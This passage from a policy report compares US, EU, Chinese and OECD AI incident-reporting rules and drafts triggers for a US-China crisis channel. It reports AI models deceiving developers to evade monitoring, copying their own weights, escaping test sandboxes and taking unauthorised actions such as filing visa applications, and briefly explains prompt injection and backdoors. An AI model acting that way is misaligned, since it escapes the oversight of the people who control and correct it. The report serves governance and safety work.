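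The older agreements are therefore a better guide to incidents that spill onto foreign networks than to those that stay inside a developer. For a spillover, the parties could borrow the "unexplained incident" of 1971 and require a notice before anyone has established the cause. Careful wording would not be enough for an internal failure or a theft of weights, because the other government would be very unlikely to find out that a notice was never sent.

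## What already counts as a reportable AI incident under current laws and guidance?

American states, the European Union and China already require some companies to report serious incidents to their own authorities. These rules matter for a US-China channel because a government can only pass on incidents it knows about, and negotiators tend to start from wording their lawyers have already accepted. The American state laws mostly require a report only after somebody has been hurt. Federal guidance from October 2026 gives a much better description of an AI agent breaking its operator's limits, but it is voluntary. China's main reporting rule has exact numbers and very short deadlines, but it covers damage to computer networks and has no category for AI.

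### California's four kinds of incident

California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

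These developers must report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
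- Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

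The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control apply only when someone is injured, though one injured person is enough. If no one is injured, a developer could have the weights of the most capable model in the country stolen and not have to report it under this law.

The statute leaves the second clause ambiguous because the clause takes its thresholds from the definition of a risk. On the more natural reading, a developer has nothing to report under this clause until more than 50 people are dead or seriously injured, or the damage exceeds $1 billion. A stricter regulator could argue that a smaller harm is reportable if it came from a risk that could have killed more than 50 people.

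Only the deception clause works as a precursor trigger, and nearly every element of it requires judgement. An agent that leaves its test environment through a connection left open by mistake, without hiding what it does, has arguably deceived nobody. An agent that deceives a customer has not deceived its developer. Even when the deception is plain, the developer must still decide whether it materially raises the risk of a disaster on the scale described above, and two honest companies could disagree about that after reading the same logs.

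"Loss of control" is also vague because the statute never defines it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses the term for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition helps a little, but it doesn't settle whether a developer has lost control of an agent that engineers shut down after an hour.

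California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. This makes sense in a state law, because supervising the US military is not California's role. It would make less sense in an agreement with China, which would probably want to know about a malfunctioning American military system more than almost any other incident.

Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The shorter deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, so it does not add to the types of incident developers must report. People outside the state government cannot yet tell how often developers have reported incidents, because the Office of Emergency Services will not start publishing anonymised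 summaries until 1 January 2027.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature originally passed in 2025 had a longer list of safety incidents, which included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical controls and a model acting autonomously without a user's request. It required developers to report such an incident, even if no one was injured, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

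An amendment that became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, replaced that list. The new text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's four incidents and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Developers benefit from having one definition, but New York gave up nearly all the precursor triggers it had written into law. An American negotiator who proposed similar triggers to China would be asking for something that New York politicians had already dropped.

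New York did keep a shorter deadline. From 1 January 2027, developers must report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition prevents a company from delaying the deadline simply by leaving its investigation open. California's law refers only to "discovering" the incident.

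The act does not count a fall in share value as property damage, so stock-market losses after an AI accident would not count toward the $1 billion threshold. It covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York. That seems to include a large enough model from a Chinese developer with users in the state, though New York is unlikely to be able to enforce the duty in China.

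Illinois followed on 7 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, lists the same four incidents. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. The Illinois Senate Democrats confirmed that the signed law has the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines as New York's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire auditors start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

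The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers run their models nationwide and will have to comply. That is probably right, and it means the same gap for stolen weights exists in all three states.

All three laws also let state officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting requirements, and a developer that follows it then satisfies the state's rule too. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how this works in Illinois. If the federal government wrote a national definition for the channel with China, companies might have to apply only that one.

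### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) includes the clearest official definition so far of an AI system exceeding its instructions.

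The agencies call this an "SI control incident", using the administration's name for AI. It occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise a policy, control or security measure. The operator must have set that measure, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or maintain human oversight. An incident counts whether it happens during development, evaluation or ordinary use, even if it affects no one outside the company.

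The federal definition covers incidents in which no one is hurt, which is its main difference from the state laws. Suppose the American agent breaks into the Chinese hospital without anyone ordering it to, and no patient is injured. California's law probably does not require a report, but under the federal definition the break-in is a control incident from the moment the agent leaves its permitted task.

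The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The two often overlap, as in the hospital, but an agent can exceed its limits without any hacking. The agencies' examples include moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders and making financial transactions without authorisation. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points to an Anthropic test model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live government website, which he thinks looks a lot like a control incident.

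A near-miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. For example, if an agent tries to reach an outside server and a firewall stops it, no control has failed, but it would be useful to know about the attempt. Hoefer argues that near-misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, not just what failed once in an accident.

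That is a good reason for a company to collect near-misses or share them with NIST, but a weaker reason to send them to another government one by one. The same guidance tells developers to build their defences expecting that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so near-misses may be very common. Officials in Beijing could receive hundreds of notices about blocked connections and overlook an important one.

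"Significant" is the hardest word in the definition to apply, because the agencies set no threshold for it, such as a number of systems affected or hours out of control. They advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list incident severity scoring as an area for future work. One company could therefore class an unauthorised email as a control incident while another ignored it. "Implicit" causes a related problem, because an operator who never wrote a rule against contacting outsiders can decide afterwards whether the agent broke one.

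### Actions directed by an attacker

The definition covers only "uninstructed" actions, those that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page. In a backdoored model, someone has trained in a hidden response to a secret signal. If either one makes an agent misbehave, the agencies treat the agent as having followed instructions and do not count the result as a control incident. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate.

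It makes engineering sense to separate incidents in which an agent obeyed an attacker from those in which it exceeded its instructions unprompted. The developer needs to keep attackers out in the first case, but may have to change how it trains the model in the second. Hoefer calls these very different events, even though they can produce similar headlines.

They look the same to the victim, however. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by the co-founder of the security company Mitiga, makes this complaint. He adds that NIST's guidance is meant for organisations that train and test agents, or perhaps deploy them, and not for the outside organisations the agents have reached. His company could gain business from worried victims, but the criticism is fair. A Chinese hospital would need to disconnect the same machines whether or not an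 attacker had hijacked the American agent.

The exclusion could also delay reports. If a bilateral trigger copied the American definition, a developer could wait to report until it had ruled out an attacker, which might take weeks. The "unexplained incident" in the 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow suggests a simple fix, which is to treat an action as uninstructed until someone shows who instructed it.

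### What American companies must tell Washington

The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance does not itself require developers to report anything to the federal government. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, its last stage calls for organisations to meet any existing legal duties and to voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with specialist AI centres at NIST and the NSA.

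The White House has used stronger language. Hoefer reports that in October its new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for doing so. It is unclear what law, if any, would punish a company that failed to disclose an incident. The force is concerned with a wider range of events than the guidance covers, including breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). So the administration has at least two ideas of what an AI incident is, and it has not said which it would bring to the talks with China.

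MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its general incident-response guidance. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. A possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm, presumably including some of the attacker-directed cases that the October definition leaves out.

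Congress passed a mandatory reporting law for cyber incidents, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022, but the rule to implement it is still not in force. CISA sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Civilian agencies must already report cyber incidents under other federal requirements, and CISA invites companies to report voluntarily.

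The CIRCIA rule would generally apply to companies in 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare and information technology, unless they count as small businesses under federal size standards. They would have 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that an incident counts only if it "actually jeopardizes" a system or its information. The general federal definition, quoted in NIST, NSA and CISA guidance, also includes events that "imminently" do so, so the new rule would not cover a near-miss.

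"Substantial" has no numerical threshold either. Companies would have to weigh factors such as how badly the incident disrupted operations, how seriously it affected safety and whether it compromised third parties. Industry groups have asked for clearer definitions, and CISA has not yet published its response.

### The European Union's serious incidents

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a "serious incident" by its consequences. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of the following:

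- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One death is enough, so the threshold is far below California's 50. But the word "irreversible" raises the threshold for disruptions. A cyberattack that shut down a power grid for two days would be serious by any ordinary standard, but engineers can usually restart a grid, so a company could argue that the disruption was reversible.

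Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. They generally have 15 days to report, but only 10 for a death and two for an infrastructure disruption. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until those dates.

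The Omnibus did not postpone the separate duty on providers of the largest general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required them to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice agreed to send a first report within a set number of days after learning that their model was involved. The number depends on the type of incident.

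| Type of incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The five-day category is the most interesting one for a channel because it covers stolen weights even if no one is hurt. It also covers "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. On paper, then, an American developer whose weights were stolen would have to report it to the EU within five days, but might never have to report it to California or the US federal government.

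The code also shows that large American developers will agree in writing to a precursor trigger, at least when they report to a regulator that promises confidentiality, although Meta refused to sign. It is less clear what the code shows about Chinese developers, since none were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

### China's numerical grades

In September 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents. They took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in China, or provides services through one.

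The measures define an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and applications on it, and that has a negative effect on the state, society or the economy. Almost any cause qualifies, since the measures list human actions, attacks, vulnerabilities, software or hardware faults, and natural disasters.

An annex sorts incidents into four grades. An incident belongs to a grade if it meets any one of several criteria, two of which are easy to compare with American thresholds.

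| Grade | Personal data leaked | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Over 100 million people | Over 100 million yuan (about $14 million) |
| Major | Over 10 million people | Over 20 million yuan (about $3 million) |
| Relatively major | Over 1 million people | Over 5 million yuan (about $700,000) |
| General | Below these levels | Below these levels |

Other criteria are based on how long critical infrastructure is down or how many people's daily lives are affected. Some cover illegal content that spreads widely after an attack on a website. Beijing regards such content as a security matter, but Washington would almost certainly refuse to include it in a shared trigger.

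Operators in China must report incidents graded "relatively major" or worse. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to inform their sector's authority and the police. Most other companies have four hours to inform the provincial office of the internet regulator. Chinese officials could learn of an incident days before American officials, who may have to wait 72 hours for a report, or 15 days in California.

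The grades spare officials from interpreting "significant" or "substantial", but applying them still takes judgment. In the first hour, nobody knows how many records an intruder copied, and "direct" loss is open to argument. If somebody copies a model's weights, the developer still has the original, so its direct loss could be counted as the cost of training the model or as nothing. The incident could be graded particularly major or general depending on which figure is used.

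### Does any Chinese rule cover a model that exceeds its instructions?

No binding Chinese rule appears to require a developer to report such a model specifically. The 2025 measures never mention AI agents, but they would cover some of the same events because their definition of an incident includes software faults. If a Chinese company's agent escaped its limits and brought down a Chinese bank's systems, the bank would have to report the outage, and would presumably describe the agent as the cause once it knew. If the agent escaped but damaged nothing, or damaged only a network abroad, the measures would probably not apply.

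China also has rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, that require a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This reporting duty is specific to AI, but it applies only to illegal content, so it would not cover an agent that breaks into a server without generating any. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks but do not define an incident.

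The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese standards bodies published in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance, discusses the danger of people losing control of advanced AI. It is advisory, so it creates no duty to report. Its discussion of this danger suggests that Chinese officials would understand the American idea of a control incident, even though Chinese law has no equivalent.

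### The OECD's vocabulary

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, has tried to give governments common terms. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harms it covers are similar to those in the EU's definition, and it calls the worse cases "serious incidents". It defines an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society so badly that it may not be able to cope using only its own resources.

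The OECD also defined an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This is the broadest precursor category in any of these documents. It includes the theft of model weights and an agent that escapes its controls, but arguably also the ordinary release of any powerful model. That breadth suits a researcher building a database, but it would work badly for a duty officer who has to decide whether to wake a counterpart in Beijing.

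In 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. They include what happened, who was harmed and what kind of system was involved. The framework creates no duty to report and sets no deadline. It could serve as a ready-made form for a channel, but China is not a member of the OECD and has said that it prefers the United Nations for global AI governance, so it may not want to adopt the form under the OECD's name.

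### The rules side by side

The OECD's definitions are missing from this table because nobody has to report under them.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Event | Threshold | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | Four critical safety incidents | Death or bodily injury for stolen weights and loss of control. Catastrophic risk means over 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
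| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers to the Department of Financial Services | Same four | Same | 72 hours, or 24 if imminent | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers to the emergency management agency and attorney general | Same four | Same | 72 hours, or 24 if imminent | 1 January 2027 |
| US guidance (NIST, NSA and CISA) | Organisations that train or test agents to NIST and the NSA | Control incident or near-miss | "Significant" for a control incident, foreseeable or imminent risk for a near-miss | None binding | Voluntary, October 2026 |
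| US cyber rule (CIRCIA) | Companies in 16 sectors to CISA | Cyber incident | "Substantial" | 72 hours, or 24 after paying a ransom | Under review |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems to national authorities | Serious incident | One death, or other serious harm | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the largest general-purpose models to the AI Office | Serious incident, including stolen weights | Same, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories | August 2025 |
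| China's 2025 measures | Network operators to sector regulators or internet regulator | Cybersecurity incident | From 1 million people's data or 5 million yuan | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 for most others | 1 November 2025 |

### Where the American and Chinese rules overlap

The clearest overlap between the Chinese and American rules is an intrusion or failure that badly disrupts critical infrastructure. China's measures already cover it, and the American cyber rule will too if the White House approves something close to the proposed version. Both definitions depend on the damage done, so they can cover AI incidents without mentioning AI. The two governments could agree that an AI system disrupting the other country's hospitals, power supply or banks is an incident without either accepting a new idea. They would still need to settle which sectors count as critical.

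Both rules put the duty to report on the victim, which is a serious limitation. In the hospital case, the Chinese hospital would report the break-in to Chinese officials, so they would already know about it. The American developer whose agent did it has the useful information, but no binding rule would require that information to reach Washington unless the incident fell under one of the state laws and the state passed the report on. A shared trigger based on existing cyber law would therefore place the duty in the wrong country. To be useful, it would need to take the description of the damage from cyber law but place the duty on the source, as the October guidance does.

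Both countries also set thresholds for financial loss. The American threshold is $1 billion, about 70 times the loss that puts an incident in China's highest grade. An agreement could use the American figure without contradicting either country's law, but it would then cover only disasters that the other country would almost certainly notice anyway. Under the Chinese figures, a moderately expensive software fault would be enough to require a report.

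A threshold for deaths is slightly easier to agree on. China's cyber incident grades concentrate on disruption, data and money, but its workplace accident rules have graded accidents by the number of deaths since 2007. The top category starts at 30 deaths or 100 serious injuries. Officials in both countries are therefore used to numerical thresholds for casualties, and the gap between 30 and 50 deaths does not look difficult to negotiate.

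### Events that neither country's rules capture

The compulsory rules on both sides leave out some of the events that a channel would be most useful for. One is a control incident that causes no damage. When an agent evades its monitoring for a week inside an American company, state law requires a report only if the agent deceived the developer and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. In China, the same incident does not seem to be reportable.

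Current rules only partly cover the theft of model weights. The American cyber rule might eventually cover it as a breach of confidential information, if the developer belongs to one of the 16 sectors and the loss counts as substantial. China's measures might cover it based on the value of what was stolen. Neither text mentions model weights, so in both countries whether a theft was reported would depend on how the company's lawyers classified it.

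A dangerous result in an internal test is not an incident under either country's rules. If a developer found that its unreleased model could design a pathogen, that would not count as something having gone wrong under these laws. California does require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. Such a finding could appear in these summaries, but three months is a long time to wait, and the state officials who receive them are not involved in the talks with China.

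Military systems are another gap. The American state laws exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk, and China's Cybersecurity Law leaves military networks to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Any notice about a military AI accident would require a new commitment.

The rules also have a gap when a criminal in a third country runs a model with public weights. The victim may have to report the attack, but no rule in either country requires the developer to look for such misuse.

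## Which AI events should a catastrophic-risk trigger name?

Proposals for the US-China channel and the research behind them point to six kinds of event: serious harm across a border, an AI agent outside its operator's control, the loss of model weights, misuse by criminals or terrorists, an AI failure in military systems, and a finding that a model has dangerous abilities. The best candidate is probably an AI agent entering the other country's networks, because this can happen well before serious harm and leaves traces on both sides. Serious cross-border harm would be the easiest trigger to agree on. A finding of dangerous abilities would give the earliest warning, but reporting it would also show a rival how far ahead the reporting country is.

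### Where the analysts start

The analysts who spoke to VOA sorted incidents by different criteria. Triolo's trigger, unauthorised access by an agent, is based on what the agent does. Chan's is based on the damage, and his example was an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Sisson sorted incidents by cause, separating accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI.

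Suppose the American agent enters the Chinese hospital's network on Monday, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away on Wednesday. The agent would meet Triolo's condition on Monday and Chan's on Wednesday. Sisson's distinction might take weeks to apply, because investigators would first have to find out whether somebody sent the agent. She was describing the range of possible incidents, not drafting a trigger, and her categories would be more useful in the follow-up, because the other side needs help with containment after an accident but needs to know who did it after an attack.

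Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told The Straits Times that agreed protocols for classifying incidents would help both sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. The drafts below are illustrative attempts at such a classification. Neither government has proposed any of them.

### Serious harm across a border

An illustrative draft could read: "A party shall notify the other if an AI system developed or run in its territory may have contributed to an event in the other's territory that killed at least 30 people, or that shut down a hospital, power grid or payment system for more than 24 hours."

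A count of deaths or a record of the outage would satisfy this draft. The figure of 30 deaths comes from the top category of China's workplace accident rules and is close to the scale researchers use. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as death, injury or loss of property on the scale of a major natural disaster, which would mean at least dozens of deaths. The paper also notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. That listing gives Chinese emergency officials a heading under which to file a notice, though it is weak evidence of how seriously the Chinese government takes the risk.

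The paper also describes catastrophes as events that persistently affect many people over a wide area. Drafters should probably leave that part out, because an explosion that killed 200 people in one town would not qualify. A count of deaths alone would also be too narrow, because Chan's hospital could close for a week without doctors being able to attribute any particular death to the closure. The draft therefore has a separate condition for outages.

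The draft leaves out everything that happens before the damage, and all harm in third countries. It also depends on someone connecting the damage to an AI system. American officials might read about the closed hospital in the press and have no reason to link it to an American company's agent. The words "may have contributed" allow them to send a notice before they are sure, but only once they have some reason to suspect a link.

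A government might refuse this trigger because giving notice would look like admitting responsibility for the deaths. The agreement could state that giving notice is not an admission of fault. That would reassure the lawyers, but it might do little to change public opinion in the country that suffered the harm.

### An agent outside its operator's control

> An illustrative draft reads, "A party shall notify the other if an AI agent run from its territory has entered a computer system in the other's territory without the system owner's permission, and the party has not established that anyone ordered the agent to do so."

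The developer's logs would show the connection, and the victim's logs should show it too. The draft avoids the phrase "loss of control" because people use it for very different situations. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, noted that the phrase already appears in Californian law, a US Senate bill and the EU's Code of Practice, but found no shared understanding of it that policymakers could act on.

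*AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report by the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, contains two definitions of loss of control, its own and the one in the Senate bill. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses a third, taken from the International AI Safety Report, in a framework for containing a system after control is lost. RAND has a fourth. The definitions differ on whether control was lost if an agent leaves its permitted task and breaks into a server, but engineers shut it down after an hour.

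| Definition | What counts as loss of control | Does the one-hour incident count? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences | Unclear |
| Institute for Security and Technology | The system departs so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results | Probably not |
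| US Senate bill, September 2025 | The system acts against instructions, exceeds its intended scope or subverts oversight, among other conditions | Probably yes |
| International AI Safety Report, as used by Gruetzemacher | The system operates outside anyone's control | No |

The narrower definitions suit worst-case planning but would work badly as alarms, because a government would have to wait until its developer had failed to regain control. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if a system gains significant resources before anyone detects it. They also found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. Both points favour sending a notice at the first intrusion.

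The Institute for Security and Technology offers a graded alternative. Its report lists seven warning signs, or indicators:

- scheming;
- manipulation;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources;
- pursuit of a goal the designers did not intend;
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

It then sets out warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, researchers have seen the signs only in tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. Level 3 covers a consistent pattern across different deployments. At Level 4, incidents are widespread, several signs appear in one case, or there is concealment or measurable harm. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures do not work.

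Two governments could agree to notify each other at Level 3, but this would be awkward because the levels mostly describe the state of the whole field, and one developer sees only its own incidents. It is also unclear whether three or more signs converging in a single case, which Level 4 mentions, would be enough by themselves to reach that level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) found unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation together in one case from British government testing, yet placed it at Level 2. The scale would probably be more useful at the dialogue's regular meetings, where officials could compare their views of the overall trend.

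Triolo's version of an access trigger is wider than the draft's because it covers systems in either country. If an American agent broke into an American company, Washington would have to notify Beijing. Chinese defenders would learn about the behaviour before it reached them. But Washington would be reporting its own companies' embarrassing incidents to a rival, and there would be many more notices. The draft's narrower trigger would miss an agent that evades its monitors inside the developer's own systems, or one that breaks into a server in Singapore.

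A government that spies on the other might also object because reporting could help expose its intelligence operations. If the United States normally reported intrusions by its stray AI agents, Chinese officials could reasonably treat an unreported intrusion as deliberate. American officials could draw the same inference about Chinese intrusions.

The two countries may also disagree about who would be sending the notices. According to Thorbecke's Bloomberg Opinion column, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering". Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered aloud whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating. If Chinese officials agree with him, they may expect the Americans to do most of the reporting under this trigger,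 which would make it easy for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington. Beijing would still risk having to send notices itself. Thorbecke reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, exploited a loophole in its isolated environment during a security test.

### Stolen or escaped model weights

An illustrative draft clause reads: "A party shall notify the other if a person or an AI system has copied the weights of an unreleased frontier model out of its developer's control without authorisation."

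Either evidence of the transfer in the developer's logs or a copy running on somebody else's machines would satisfy this draft. The words "or an AI system" cover a model that copies itself. The draft does not cover a theft that nobody notices, or the theft of training methods, which could let a rival build a similar model without taking the weights. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments help to protect both the weights and the training methods.

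Washington has an obvious reason to refuse a requirement to report stolen model weights. If an American company's weights were stolen, China would be one of the first suspects, and it would learn from the notice that the company had discovered the theft. If somebody else had taken them, China would learn that a copy was in circulation and might be for sale. An exception for cases in which one party suspects the other would solve this problem, but very few thefts would then have to be reported, because American officials could almost always claim to suspect China.

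For now the duty would fall mainly on American companies, but that may be changing. In the Project Syndicate commentary *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin report that Chinese officials have visited the country's laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. They also describe a framework that sorts models into three zones. It comes from the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

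- A developer can safely publish a green-zone model in full.
- A yellow-zone model calls for a staged release, access for approved researchers only, or hosting on the developer's own servers while it assesses the weights.
- The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model until there has been a review.

If Chinese companies start to withhold their red-zone models, they will have secret weights to lose, and the two countries' duties will become more equal.

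A party could also give a few days' notice before a developer publishes the weights of a yellow-zone model, since the developer chooses the date, much as a government chooses the date of a missile test. That would give foreign defenders a little time to prepare for a model that nobody can recall. According to The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*, Bessent said of the Chinese, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are." If he is right, Beijing may now have its own reasons to look at such releases more carefully. But Chinese developers would resent anything that resembled asking Washington for permission.

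### Misuse for a biological or cyber attack

> Illustrative draft: A party shall notify the other if it has credible evidence that a non-state group is using an AI system to prepare a biological attack, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, that could reach the other's territory.

This family probably has the most political support of the six, because it concerns a common enemy, terrorists and criminals. Both governments raised the subject in 2026. A developer's record of the conversations that led it to close an account could satisfy the draft if there was also some sign of action, such as an order for laboratory equipment. Alarming questions to a chatbot should not be enough on their own, since students and novelists ask them too.

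The draft's main gap is open models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can see much less of how people use them, as Lee and Hedlin point out. A group that ran a Chinese model on its own computers would leave no conversations for anyone to review. The police might find the computers, but probably late in the preparations or after the attack. The draft also omits attacks by the two governments themselves, which neither would report.

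Officials might hesitate to report a plot because a useful notice would reveal how they learned of it, whether from an informant, an intercepted message or a company that reads its users' conversations. A trigger for misuse in general could also cause disputes. China's spy chief has warned that AI could threaten political and ideological stability, according to The News International, and Beijing could use such a trigger to ask Washington to report Chinese dissidents who write pamphlets with a chatbot. The draft therefore names only biological attacks and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

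Misuse is also hard to tell apart from loss of control in the first hours of an incident, because the same abilities can produce both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which explains how the company prepared its most capable model for release, treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as two routes to severe cyber harm. OpenAI says it needs safeguards for both. Officials should be able to send the notice first and choose the category later, as with the "unexplained" incidents of the 1971 agreement.

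### AI failure in nuclear command or military operations

An illustrative draft reads, "A party shall notify the other if an AI system malfunctions or acts without authorisation in a way that disrupts the party's nuclear command or warning systems, or sends a weapon, aircraft or vessel towards the other's forces or territory."

An adversary's radar can often detect a stray drone or missile, so the adversary can check reporting under the second half of the draft, but only the party's own operators would know about a fault in a nuclear warning system. The draft covers weapons regardless of payload because the Indian missile of 2022 showed that a trigger is weaker when it depends on a condition only the sender can verify.

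A human decision between an AI system's error and the resulting harm would create a gap in the reporting duty. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. If an AI system wrongly labelled a fishing boat as a missile launcher and an officer ordered a strike, the officer's government could say that the system had only given advice and that no notice was due. The understanding that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting would not close this gap. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", but nobody has published a definition of "major".

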